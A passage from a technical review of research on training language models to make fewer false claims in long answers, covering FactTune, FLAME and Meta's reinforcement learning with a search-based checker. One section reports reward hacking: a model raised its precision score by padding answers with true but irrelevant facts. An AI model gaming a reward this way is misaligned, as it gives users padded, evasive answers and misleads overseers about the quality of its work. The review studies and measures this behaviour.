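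Tian and colleagues suspect that the word match always errs in the same direction, while GPT-3.5 sometimes merges answers that differ and sometimes separates answers that agree. DPO uses only the order of two scores, so an error that lowers both by a similar amount does not change it, but errors in both directions can reverse it. Tian and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and did not try GPT-4 as the judge because of its cost.

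They also tried to find the facts to test with less computation. A program picked out the names in a biography, or the noun phrases in a medical answer, and the model filled in each one again several times. With the word match and the largest group, this version reached 0.693 on biographies, far below the 0.840 from questions about claims, but the two tied at 0.673 on medical questions.

### When agreement is a poor guide

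FactTune-MC works only if a model's sampled answers agree more often when they are right. Later research found that this depends on the model's training. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on short factual questions. Semantic entropy measures the spread of the sampled answers after grouping them by meaning. In base models, which have learned only to predict text, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78. In models that had also learned to follow instructions, the AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

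Instruction training made the models more certain of their mistakes. Across five pairs of models and 22,267 questions, the base models gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with a probability of at least 95%, while their instruction-trained versions gave between 560 and 2,061. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each of these questions, the instruction-trained models gave the same invented name again for 68.4% of their errors.

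Tian and colleagues took all their confidence samples from the base version of Llama-1, where agreement between samples should be more informative. Repeating their method with samples from a current chat model may give a much weaker training signal.

Agreement between samples also fails to detect widespread misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a test of semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. With five samples per question, the method reached an AUROC of only 0.58, because models repeat the common mistake with confidence. When answers are ranked by agreement, such a mistake raises an answer's score, so training on these rankings could strengthen the mistake.

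### Results on biographies and medical questions

Tian and colleagues used FActScore to count right and wrong claims in the tuned models' answers, treating a claim as wrong if Wikipedia did not support it. On medical questions, a right claim also had to be relevant to the question. These are the averages per answer for Llama-2 7B. The last row is Llama-2-Chat, the version Meta trained for conversation using human preferences.

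| | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Share right | Medical: right | Medical: wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned baseline | 12.19 | 5.19 | 0.701 | 11.75 | 6.75 | 0.635 |
| FactTune-FS | 17.06 | 2.00 | 0.895 | 12.53 | 3.47 | 0.783 |
| FactTune-MC | 11.31 | 2.06 | 0.846 | 11.41 | 4.80 | 0.704 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 0.748 | 9.63 | 5.50 | 0.636 |

On biographies, both versions made about 60% fewer wrong claims than the baseline. FactTune-FS also made 40% more correct claims, although its score doesn't reward detail. FactTune-MC made 7% fewer correct claims, and part of its improvement came from writing less. Its biographies contained about 13 claims, compared with the baseline's 17. The gains on medical questions were smaller, with FactTune-FS making about half as many wrong claims as the baseline and FactTune-MC just under a third fewer.

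The results for Llama-1 were less even. FactTune-MC, which is meant to work without reference documents, cut the number of wrong claims in the model's biographies from 12.16 to 2.94 but also lost almost a quarter of the right ones. Its weakest result was on medical questions, where the number of wrong claims rose from 6.31 to 6.88 and the share of right claims rose only from 0.630 to 0.642.

In the paper's best-known comparison, FactTune-FS had a 58% lower error rate than Llama-2-Chat on biographies (10.5% against 25.2%) and a 40% lower rate on medical questions (21.7% against 36.4%). FactTune-FS had an advantage because, unlike Llama-2-Chat, it had trained on these two tasks.

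Tian and colleagues also applied the method to Llama-2-Chat, which is closer to how a company would use it. The gains were smaller. FactTune-FS cut wrong claims from 6.41 to 4.06 in biographies, but only from 5.50 to 5.25 in medical answers. FactTune-MC slightly increased wrong claims in medical answers, from 5.50 to 5.69.

The researchers compared FactTune with two methods that intervene while the model generates text, without retraining it. Inference-time intervention shifts the model's internal activations in a direction associated with correct claims. DoLa chooses words by contrasting the predictions of different layers of the network. On medical questions with Llama-2, the share of correct claims was 0.730 with inference-time intervention and 0.704 with FactTune-MC, though inference-time intervention had used FActScore labels to find its direction. Adding DoLa to FactTune-FS helped in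 three of four cases but lowered the share of correct claims in Llama-2's biographies from 0.895 to 0.865.

### The check by people

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to train FactTune-FS and to grade it, so the model could have learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. FactTune-MC doesn't have this problem, because its training score didn't use Wikipedia. To test FactTune-FS, the researchers hired people to read answers by Llama-1 7B and count the facts and the incorrect facts, using a Wikipedia article to check them.

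| | Graded by | Baseline | FactTune-FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 0.582 | 0.846 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 0.669 | 0.921 |
| Medical questions | People | 0.662 | 0.838 |
| Medical questions | FActScore | 0.534 | 0.806 |

On biographies, human evaluators measured an accuracy gain of 26 points and FActScore measured 25, so the improvement is real, although FActScore rated both models about eight points too high. On medical questions, human evaluators measured a gain of 18 points and FActScore measured 27. A checker with the same error rates on both models' answers would understate the true gain, so either FActScore's errors favored the tuned model or the evaluators' mistakes hid part of the gain.

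### A plainer style

The tuned models wrote in a different style, which could explain some leniency. Tian and colleagues describe the tuned models' sentences as simpler, more direct and less like storytelling. GPT-4 rated FactTune-FS as less conversational than the baseline on 31 of 40 questions for Llama-1 and 21 of 32 for Llama-2.

The baseline model's biography of the Indian businessman Mukesh Ambani follows his life from birth through university to his company, but wrongly gives his birthplace as Mumbai. FactTune-FS's version correctly gives Aden, in Yemen, but it opens with his wealth, reaches his birth halfway through and leaves out his education. FactTune-FS's biography of the filmmaker Greta Gerwig names the same two films twice and credits her with a Best Actress nomination for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not act in.

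### Other people and other questions

The people in the test biographies were new to the model, but the task was the same as in training, and every subject had a Wikipedia page. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) repeated the biography experiment with Llama-2 7B, using 500 people for training and 183 for testing. FActScore rose only from 37.9 to 41.6, and wrong claims fell from 21.8 to 20.7 per biography.

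The much lower starting point suggests that the people in their test set were harder to write about. If nearly every sampled biography of an obscure person is mostly wrong, the preferred answer in a pair is only slightly more accurate than the other. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained five other methods but not FactTune.

In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the gain carries over to other tasks. For each of two chat models, they built about 2,700 pairs of biographies, ranked them with FActScore and trained the model on them with DPO.

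| Test | Llama-2 7B Chat | Llama-3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| New biographies, FActScore | 82.1 → 87.4 | 86.4 → 91.9 |
| Open-ended requests, FActScore | 60.4 → 62.4 | 69.1 → 72.3 |
| Questions with a false premise, accuracy | 23.0 → 36.2 | 82.9 → 56.0 |
| Short factual questions, accuracy | 68.1 → 65.1 | 74.3 → 70.2 |

Wrong claims fell by 29% and 41% in biographies but by only 4% and 10% in answers to open-ended requests. Both models got worse at short factual questions, and on questions with a false premise one improved while the other got worse. Yuan and colleagues also found that the tuned Llama-2's word choices differed from the original model's almost three times as often in biographies as in other long answers, so the training had mainly changed how the model wrote biographies.

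As the number of training pairs grew, scores on biographies and open-ended requests soon levelled off, and accuracy on short questions fell sharply. Yuan and colleagues also grouped pairs by the gap between the two answers' scores and trained on equal numbers from each group. Outside biographies, gaps of 0.1 to 0.2 worked better than larger ones. So although dropping pairs with close scores may remove wrong labels, choosing those with the widest gaps isn't necessarily better.

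Tian and colleagues did not test how the tuned models handle requests unrelated to biographies or medicine, such as writing a story or solving an equation. Lin and colleagues criticised them for overlooking how tuning affects the models' ability to follow instructions.

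## FLAME and factuality within general instruction training

FactTune trained models to write biographies and medical answers. A chat assistant also has to explain, plan, calculate and tell stories, and developers usually train it in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers to many kinds of requests. In the second, preference training, it learns to write answers that people or a reward model rate more highly. In 2024, Lin and colleagues asked why this training can make a model's answers less factually accurate while improving them in other ways.

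FLAME measured how instruction training affected the factuality of Llama-2 70B, Meta's largest open model of 2023. The pretrained model, prompted with five example biographies, had a FActScore of 53.1. Fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations, lowered the score to 44.7, and DPO for following instructions lowered it to 42.3. The final model made more correct claims per biography than the pretrained one (24.6 against 15.3), but also more wrong claims (35.0 against 13.5).

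Some of this comes from longer answers. The model that rated answers during preference training often gave higher ratings to longer, more detailed ones, and DPO made answers to general requests 64% longer on average. But the score had already fallen during fine-tuning, when the model was only being trained to imitate people's answers.

### Better training answers, worse models

To study the cause, Lin and colleagues ran a pilot on biographies with Llama-2 7B. They expected that a model would become more factual only if trained on answers more accurate than its own, so they had the pretrained model write biographies with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt. They then trained some models on these biographies and others on biographies written without passages, and tested all of them without passages.

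| Model | FActScore | Right claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own answers | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on retrieval-based answers | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own answers ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-based answers preferred to own answers | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

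Retrieval raised the pretrained model's FActScore by 16 points, but fine-tuning the model on those retrieval-based answers gave a score of 35.7, about two points lower than fine-tuning it on its own answers without retrieval. DPO on the model's own answers, ranked by FActScore as in FactTune, scored highest of the trained models. When DPO instead always preferred retrieval-based answers to the model's unaided ones, the score fell to 23.5, and the model made almost 50% more wrong claims than after fine-tuning on the same retrieval-based answers.

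On the test people, the last model in the table wrote biographies with about 48 claims, while the retrieval-based biographies had about 35 and the pretrained model's own had 36, so the model was not simply copying longer biographies. Still, its preferred and rejected answers may have differed consistently in style as well as in facts, and the pilot can't separate the two.

### Training on facts a model does not know

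Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieved passages brought in facts the model didn't know. Suppose a training biography correctly says that Hanna Verlund, the invented botanist, won the Alm Medal in 1976. A model that has never seen this fact may learn little about Verlund from the sentence, but it may well learn that a botanist's biography should include a medal and a year.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea with short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They collected 170 answers to each question from the pretrained model, using ten different prompts, and called a fact unknown if none was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

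The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes over the data, the model had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and the more unknown facts the data contained, the worse it did on new questions. A simple formula fits the results well:

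$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and each $N$ is the number of examples of that type the model has learned so far. If half the data is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should reach about 40.5% accuracy, and one that has learned everything about 36.4%. In the most extreme case, when Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on questions the pretrained model had reliably answered correctly was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

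They tested one model on short answers, and warned that filtering out unknown facts still needed testing on long ones. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned for only about three passes over the training data, yet wrong claims increased, so memorising unfamiliar facts may not be the whole explanation.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that can't work out an answer can still lower its training error by giving the typical answer to similar questions, and it may then do the same with unfamiliar questions after training. They tested this with Llama-2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one data set, the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. The trained model answered familiar questions normally, but its answers moved towards an even split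 between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

Kang and colleagues trained a model on open trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The model then gave this answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers regardless of familiarity, the model gave this answer equally often on all questions. By this account, training a model on full, confident biographies of people it knows nothing about teaches it to write such biographies for unfamiliar people.

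A reward model, which learns to predict scores, can fail in the same way. Kang and colleagues trained two of them to predict FActScore-based rewards, one from GPT-3.5's answers and one from the answers of Llama-2 7B, the model they wanted to improve. GPT-3.5's answers contained correct facts that Llama-2 had not learned, so the first reward model tended to give unfamiliar claims high scores. In the second model's training data, unfamiliar claims mostly had low scores, and it did not overrate them.

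After supervised fine-tuning alone, the share of true claims in biographies was 0.47. After reinforcement learning, it was 0.53 with the first reward model and 0.64 with the second. For film and book plots, the share was 0.45 after supervised fine-tuning alone, 0.54 with the first reward model and 0.80 with the second. Training with the second reward model led to about as many true claims as training with the first, and far fewer false ones.

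### Guessing or interference

Later work confirms that training on unfamiliar facts can do harm but disputes the reason. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the short-question experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Accuracy on facts the model already knew but was not trained on rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. It stayed stable when the training data contained no unknown facts.

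Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model the locations of invented places. Some had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the model were only learning to guess, both kinds should lower its accuracy on real places by similar amounts. With a million invented places, the name-like ones lowered it by 39 points and the codes by at most four. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly overwrite facts about similar things, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make a model misplace Milan.

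Penalizing KL divergence from an earlier copy of the model reduced the drop in factual accuracy from about 15 points to two. The penalty also helped when Kaplan and colleagues trained on 15,000 general instructions. Factual accuracy fell 1.7 points from its peak instead of 7.4, with no loss of helpfulness.

The two explanations can both be right. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts a model once knew, while Kang and colleagues looked at questions it could never answer. A biography of an obscure person mostly raises questions of the second kind, so the tendency to guess probably matters more for FLAME's test.

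The mix of new and known facts in the training data also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained a small model on invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. When every training fact of one type was new, such as all the degree subjects, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. A few new facts did more damage when the data contained no known facts of the same type. Adding some known facts late in training repaired much of the damage.

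*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that removing unfamiliar facts from training data makes models more truthful but less helpful. Lin and colleagues designed FLAME to avoid this trade-off.

### Separate data for facts and for helpfulness

FLAME changes both stages of instruction training, but only for requests that call for facts. The fine-tuned model identifies these requests by answering whether a reply needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. It put 1,013 of the 3,200 Open Assistant requests in the factual group, including "Please give me a brief history of coffee". It left out a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. The sorting is rough, since the factual group also included a cubic equation.

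FLAME's supervised fine-tuning keeps the human-written answers for the other 2,187 requests. For each factual request, it uses ten answers from the pretrained model, which is prompted with five similar requests and their human answers to show the format. This should teach the model how to answer a request without having to state facts it doesn't know.

For preference training, the fine-tuned model writes four answers to each of about 20,000 further requests and rates them from 1 to 5 for how well they follow the instruction. The highest- and lowest-rated answers form a pair. For factual requests, a checker also scores the same answers by factual precision, and the most and least precise form a second pair. FLAME drops this second pair if the two answers' instruction ratings differ by more than half a point, because otherwise very short answers could be preferred for their precision alone.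 DPO then trains on 18,603 pairs for following instructions and 4,211 for factuality.

### What FLAME changed

Lin and colleagues tested helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model that had gone through both standard training stages. The first row below is the baseline, so its win rate is 50% by definition.

| Fine-tuning | Preference pairs | Win rate | FActScore, biographies | Right / wrong claims |
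|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Instructions | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| Standard | Factuality | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| Standard | Both | 51.7% | 44.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| FLAME | Instructions | 50.4% | 46.3 | 24.0 / 28.7 |
| FLAME | Both | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 |

The full method raised FActScore by 5.6 points, cut wrong claims by 19%, and slightly increased the number of correct ones. Its 51.2% win rate is effectively a tie, since chance alone could move a result on 805 requests by three points either way. Training on the factuality pairs alone improved accuracy but made the model clearly less helpful.

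The changed fine-tuning accounted for most of the gain on biographies, adding 4.0 points by itself, compared with 2.6 for the factuality pairs. On the 241 AlpacaEval requests that called for facts, the factuality pairs added more, and the full method raised FActScore from 41.6 to 48.7. The model still wrote twice as many wrong claims per biography as the pretrained model given five examples, but it also wrote about 70% more correct ones.

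Sorting the requests mattered for helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues built factuality pairs from all requests, the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%, although biographies became slightly more accurate. The evidence for scoring helpfulness and factuality separately was weaker. Building the factuality pairs from a weighted sum of both scores gave almost the same FActScore and a win rate of 50.1%.

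### The checker against human-marked errors

FLAME's checker uses a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to verify claims against ten Wikipedia passages. It retrieves the passages once, using the user's request as the query, so they may contain no relevant evidence for a claim about a minor detail.

Lin and colleagues compared the checker with people's markings of errors in answers from several language models. They ranked the answers by number of errors, once using the checker and once using the human markings, and measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The checker reached 0.34. If there are no ties, it ordered a pair of answers the same way as the human markings about 67% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Using five passages lowered τ to 0.32, and judging whole sentences instead of claims lowered it to 0.25. The test measures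 the training signal only indirectly, because it ranked answers by their number of errors, while the training used the share of correct claims.

A checker this weak will mislabel many pairs, though probably fewer when it compares only the best and worst of four answers. Having the model first classify which sentences needed checking lowered FActScore from 45.0 to 42.9, probably because it often misclassified them.

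### Repeating FLAME

In 2026, Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME at 70 billion parameters. They used open reward models because Lin and colleagues had not released theirs, and a newer judge because the original had been retired. The biography FActScore was 54.2, higher than the published 47.9, but the win rate was 37.7% instead of 51.2%. The drop in win rate is too large to be chance, though the substituted reward models and judge may explain some of it. In this version, the accuracy gain came with a considerable loss of helpfulness.

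In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested only the fine-tuning stage, using Qwen3 4B and about 3,500 Open Assistant requests. They compared FLAME with methods that check whether each claim in the training answers is known or true. The results below are for biographies of 500 people.

| Training answers | Claims supported | Supported claims in total | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
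| Human-written | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Model's own, keeping only claims that Wikipedia supports | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Human-written, without claims the model finds improbable | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Human-written, without claims the model can't recall | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Training with FLAME did no better than training on the human-written answers. FLAME treats everything the pretrained model writes as part of the model's knowledge, but the model's answers also contain invented claims, and training on them may teach it to invent more. A 4-billion-parameter model probably produces more invented claims than the 70-billion-parameter model Lin and colleagues used, which could explain why fine-tuning helped in their work but not here.

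Removing claims that the model couldn't recall when asked about them in several ways gave the highest precision, but the model then refused half the biography requests and made half as many supported claims. Removing claims that the pretrained model gave a low probability raised precision by nine points with almost no loss of supported claims, the best trade-off in the comparison.

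## Reinforcement learning with a search-based checker in the loop

FactTune and FLAME did all their checking before preference training began, so the checker could be slow. In August 2025, a group at Meta, including three FLAME researchers, released a method that runs a search-based checker during training. They published it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

### Reasoning models made more false claims

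In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) began by comparing two reasoning models from early 2025 with non-reasoning models from the same developers. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Chen and colleagues used six sets of prompts that call for long factual answers and scored the answers with VeriScore.

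| Model | Reasoning | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 55.0 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 44.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | No | 51.4 | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 38.3 | 27.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 was about 10 points less precise than its counterpart, and QwQ-32B was about 13 points less precise. QwQ-32B also made more supported claims, so it may have traded accuracy for detail, but DeepSeek-R1 did worse on both measures. GPT-4o, judging general quality, still chose QwQ-32B's answers in 68% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 55%, so this kind of judge can evidently favor an answer that contains more false claims.

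Chen and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code neglects factuality, though they did not test this directly.

Tests on newer models point the same way but use different tasks. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off on short trivia questions. Some answers that were right without thinking became wrong with it, which the researchers call "thinking-induced hallucination". In *PhantomBench* (2026), reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones on questions they lacked the knowledge to answer, but a larger thinking budget did not raise the rate. *HalluWorld* (2026) covers Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Extended thinking lowered Opus's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions it could answer by reading the supplied text closely, but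 raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about what would happen next. None of these tests scores long answers claim by claim, so they don't show how large the gap is in long answers by current models.

### A reward with three parts

The Meta group wanted to train a model to think in ways that make its final answer more accurate. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which the checker supports $F$, the reward is

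$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,B$$

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second rewards detail. In the third, $B$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count. The checker reads only the final text, and an answer that doesn't separate its thinking from that text in the required format gets a reward of −1.

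The judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model from 2024 and the same model the group trained. It first writes its own answer, then decides whether the new answer follows the user's instructions better. It is prompted not to verify facts or let length influence the decision. This term therefore measures whether training has made the answers less useful than the starting model's.

Suppose an answer has nine claims and the checker supports eight, so the first term is 8/10, or 0.80. A tenth claim raises the term to 9/11 (0.818) if the checker supports it and lowers it to 8/11 (0.727) if not. If the chance of support is $p$, the expected value is $(8+p)/11$, which exceeds 0.80 only when $p$ is above 0.80. In general, $p$ must exceed the current value of the term, $F/(T+1)$. Adding a claim to an accurate answer therefore raises the expected value only if the claim is very likely to be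 supported. If the first term is 0.26, even a claim with a one-in-three chance of support raises the expected value, though deleting the worst claims would raise the term more.

The detail term lowers the threshold. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a tenth claim that the checker supports adds $0.1 \times \log(10/9)$, or about 0.011, which lowers the threshold to about 0.72. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the threshold falls only to 0.79.

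These thresholds apply to the chance that the checker supports a claim, which differs from the chance that the claim is true. If the checker supports 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a claim needs about an 83% chance of being true to reach the 0.80 threshold and a 70% chance to reach 0.72.

The denominator also narrows the gap between the two answers about Hanna Verlund, the invented botanist. On plain precision, the one-sentence answer scored 1.0 and the ten-claim biography 0.7. The Meta group's first term gives them 0.67 and 0.64, because the added 1 lowers the score more for an answer with few claims. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the biography scores higher, 0.84 to 0.78. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, it also scores higher, 0.74 to 0.67, if the judge prefers the biography, but not the one-sentence answer, to the reference. As Amatya and colleagues point out, the first term rises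 with the number of claims at any fixed precision, so it encourages longer answers even when $\lambda$ is zero.

### From two minutes to five seconds

The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, mostly because it processed sentences and claims one at a time. Chen and colleagues cut the average to under five seconds by processing them in parallel. Their version sends all of an answer's sentences to the claim-extracting model in one batch, runs the Google searches concurrently, and then sends all the claims to the verifier in another batch.

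The final training run used about 3,900 prompts and four answers to each. Checking those answers one at a time would take about three weeks at two minutes each, and less than a day at five seconds. The faster checking used 32 H100 graphics cards, as many as the group used for the training updates. The cards ran eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B, which extracted and verified the claims.

For the final tests, Chen and colleagues went back to the original VeriScore, with its smaller extraction and verification models, and used GPT-4o to judge general quality. Gains that remain after this change are less likely to come from quirks of the Llama models. But both versions of VeriScore split answers in the same way and rely on Google search, so errors in those steps could affect both training and testing.

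### Training and results

Chen and colleagues first tried to pick factual questions out of real conversations with chatbots, but the model sorting them let through many poor ones. They then had Llama 4 write 7,000 new questions modelled on real requests and on LongFact, a set of factual prompts. One question was how a typical credit card calculates interest.

Supervised fine-tuning came first, on 3,000 of the questions. The starting model wrote ten answers to each, guided by two worked examples of careful thinking, and the most precise answer became the training example. One worked example, about a French cave, includes the thought that three teenagers discovered it, followed by doubts about their names and a decision to leave them out.

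The researchers then continued training in two ways and compared the results. For DPO, they again sampled ten answers per question and chose the pair with the largest gap in precision. The gap had to exceed 0.1. The two answers also had to be within about 10% of each other in length, because training on pairs of unequal length had led models to write less. This left 3,700 pairs. For online training, they used a variant of GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the answers sampled for a question but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a small difference in reward between two answers stays small.

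These are averages over the six sets of prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the starting model's.

| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4% |

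The hallucination rate fell by 23.1 points, and the model made 23% more supported claims. The fine-tuning stage produced nearly half of the gain in precision but also reduced the number of supported claims by a quarter. GRPO then raised that number above its original level.

The gains varied between prompt sets. Precision on biographies rose from 25.9 to 47.1, so the checker still rejected more than half of the claims. On FACTORY, a set of difficult, human-verified prompts, precision rose from 22.2 to 54.8. The win rate was 65% on LongFact and 60% on biographies, but between 47% and 53% on the other four sets, so the trained model was about as helpful as before on those.

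DPO nearly matched GRPO on precision, but its win rate was far lower. The DPO pairs depended on precision alone, while the GRPO reward also included the judge's verdict. FLAME had already shown that pairs can take helpfulness into account, but Chen and colleagues report no DPO run that did so. Their comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of training on freshly sampled answers from the benefit of a better reward.

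The experiment also has no model trained on the same reward without the thinking step, so it doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. The chains of thought and the answers got longer quickly early in training, then levelled off. Llama-3.1-70B labelled the strategies in the chains, and the most common included summarising, explaining, defining and comparing, whereas models trained on mathematics mostly check their work, explore alternatives and backtrack. Llama-3.1-70B also rated how much each chain helped the answer, but it gave nearly all of them 9 out of 10, and the group left those ratings out of the main paper.

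### True statements that do not answer the question

To find out what each part of the reward did, Chen and colleagues trained the model again with different weights.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Factual precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
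| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

After training on precision alone, the model made 28% more supported claims than before and less than half as many unsupported ones, even though such training might be expected to produce short answers. GPT-4o still preferred its answers in only 43.5% of cases.

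Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, a model identified him as an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The checker found support for these facts, so the answer scored well on precision and detail even though it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

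This is reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. The first term makes this easy because a general fact about immigration law has a chance of support close to 1, which is above any threshold. Adding ten such facts to the answer with eight supported claims out of nine raises its first term from 0.80 to 0.90 and also raises the plain share of supported claims, but the answer is no more accurate about its subject.

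Adding the detail term without the relevance term made the problem worse. Precision rose to 74.5 and supported claims to 38.3, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. On closer reading, Chen and colleagues found more general statements of this kind. The size of the change is odd, because with $\lambda = 0.01$, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of it.

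Adding the relevance term raised the win rate above 50%. Compared with training on precision alone, the model lost only 1.6 points of precision and one supported claim per answer. The researchers chose this version, with no detail term, as their main model. Adding a small detail term increased supported claims by 13% but lowered precision by one point. With a larger detail term, the model made 88% more supported claims than the starting model, but the irrelevant statements returned.

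The win rate is only an indirect sign of irrelevant material, because a judge may dislike an answer for other reasons. To look for irrelevant material directly, Amatya and colleagues trained a model with the Meta group's reward and had a language model mark "filler claims", which are supported claims that do not address the prompt. Filler appeared in 36% of the biographies, and the reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer. The relevance term contributed too little to prevent this.

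Their run does not show that the reward increased filler, since the other models that wrote long answers put filler in up to 46% of their biographies. The run also used only a tenth of the published training steps, and its reward stayed flat. The filler counts are probably too high. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims by hand, they agreed with only 55% of the language model's "irrelevant" labels.

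### Checking claims against a hidden text

An online reward can use a search engine as a source of evidence. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues describe a method that collects the evidence in advance. They trained two small reasoning models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, using GRPO without a KL penalty.

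Wang and colleagues used two kinds of long-answer training data. In the first, the model received a web text of 32,000 to 80,000 characters and a question about it, and the checker compared each claim in the answer with that text. In the second, the model received only an open question and had to answer from memory. These questions were built from trivia questions that MiMo-7B had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, so that it would be able to recall the facts. The checker verified each answer against the search results for the original trivia question, and the model did not see these results. Fixing the documents in advance avoids searching during training, but the checker can confirm only what those documents contain.

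Wang and colleagues gave an answer 1 point if the checker supported every claim and 0 otherwise, then subtracted up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for giving little information. Under this reward, an answer with few details scores higher on average than a detailed one if it is more than 20 percentage points more likely to be free of errors, as is often the case when the detailed answer is a long biography.

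The models became more accurate and wrote less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with access to search, checked the biographies and the LongFact answers, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B checked the answers about supplied texts.

| Test | Model | Claims supported | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | MiMo-7B | 85.2% → 94.0% | 14.2 → 5.4 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 |
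| Biographies | MiMo-7B | 19.1% → 27.2% | 19.7 → 11.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 |
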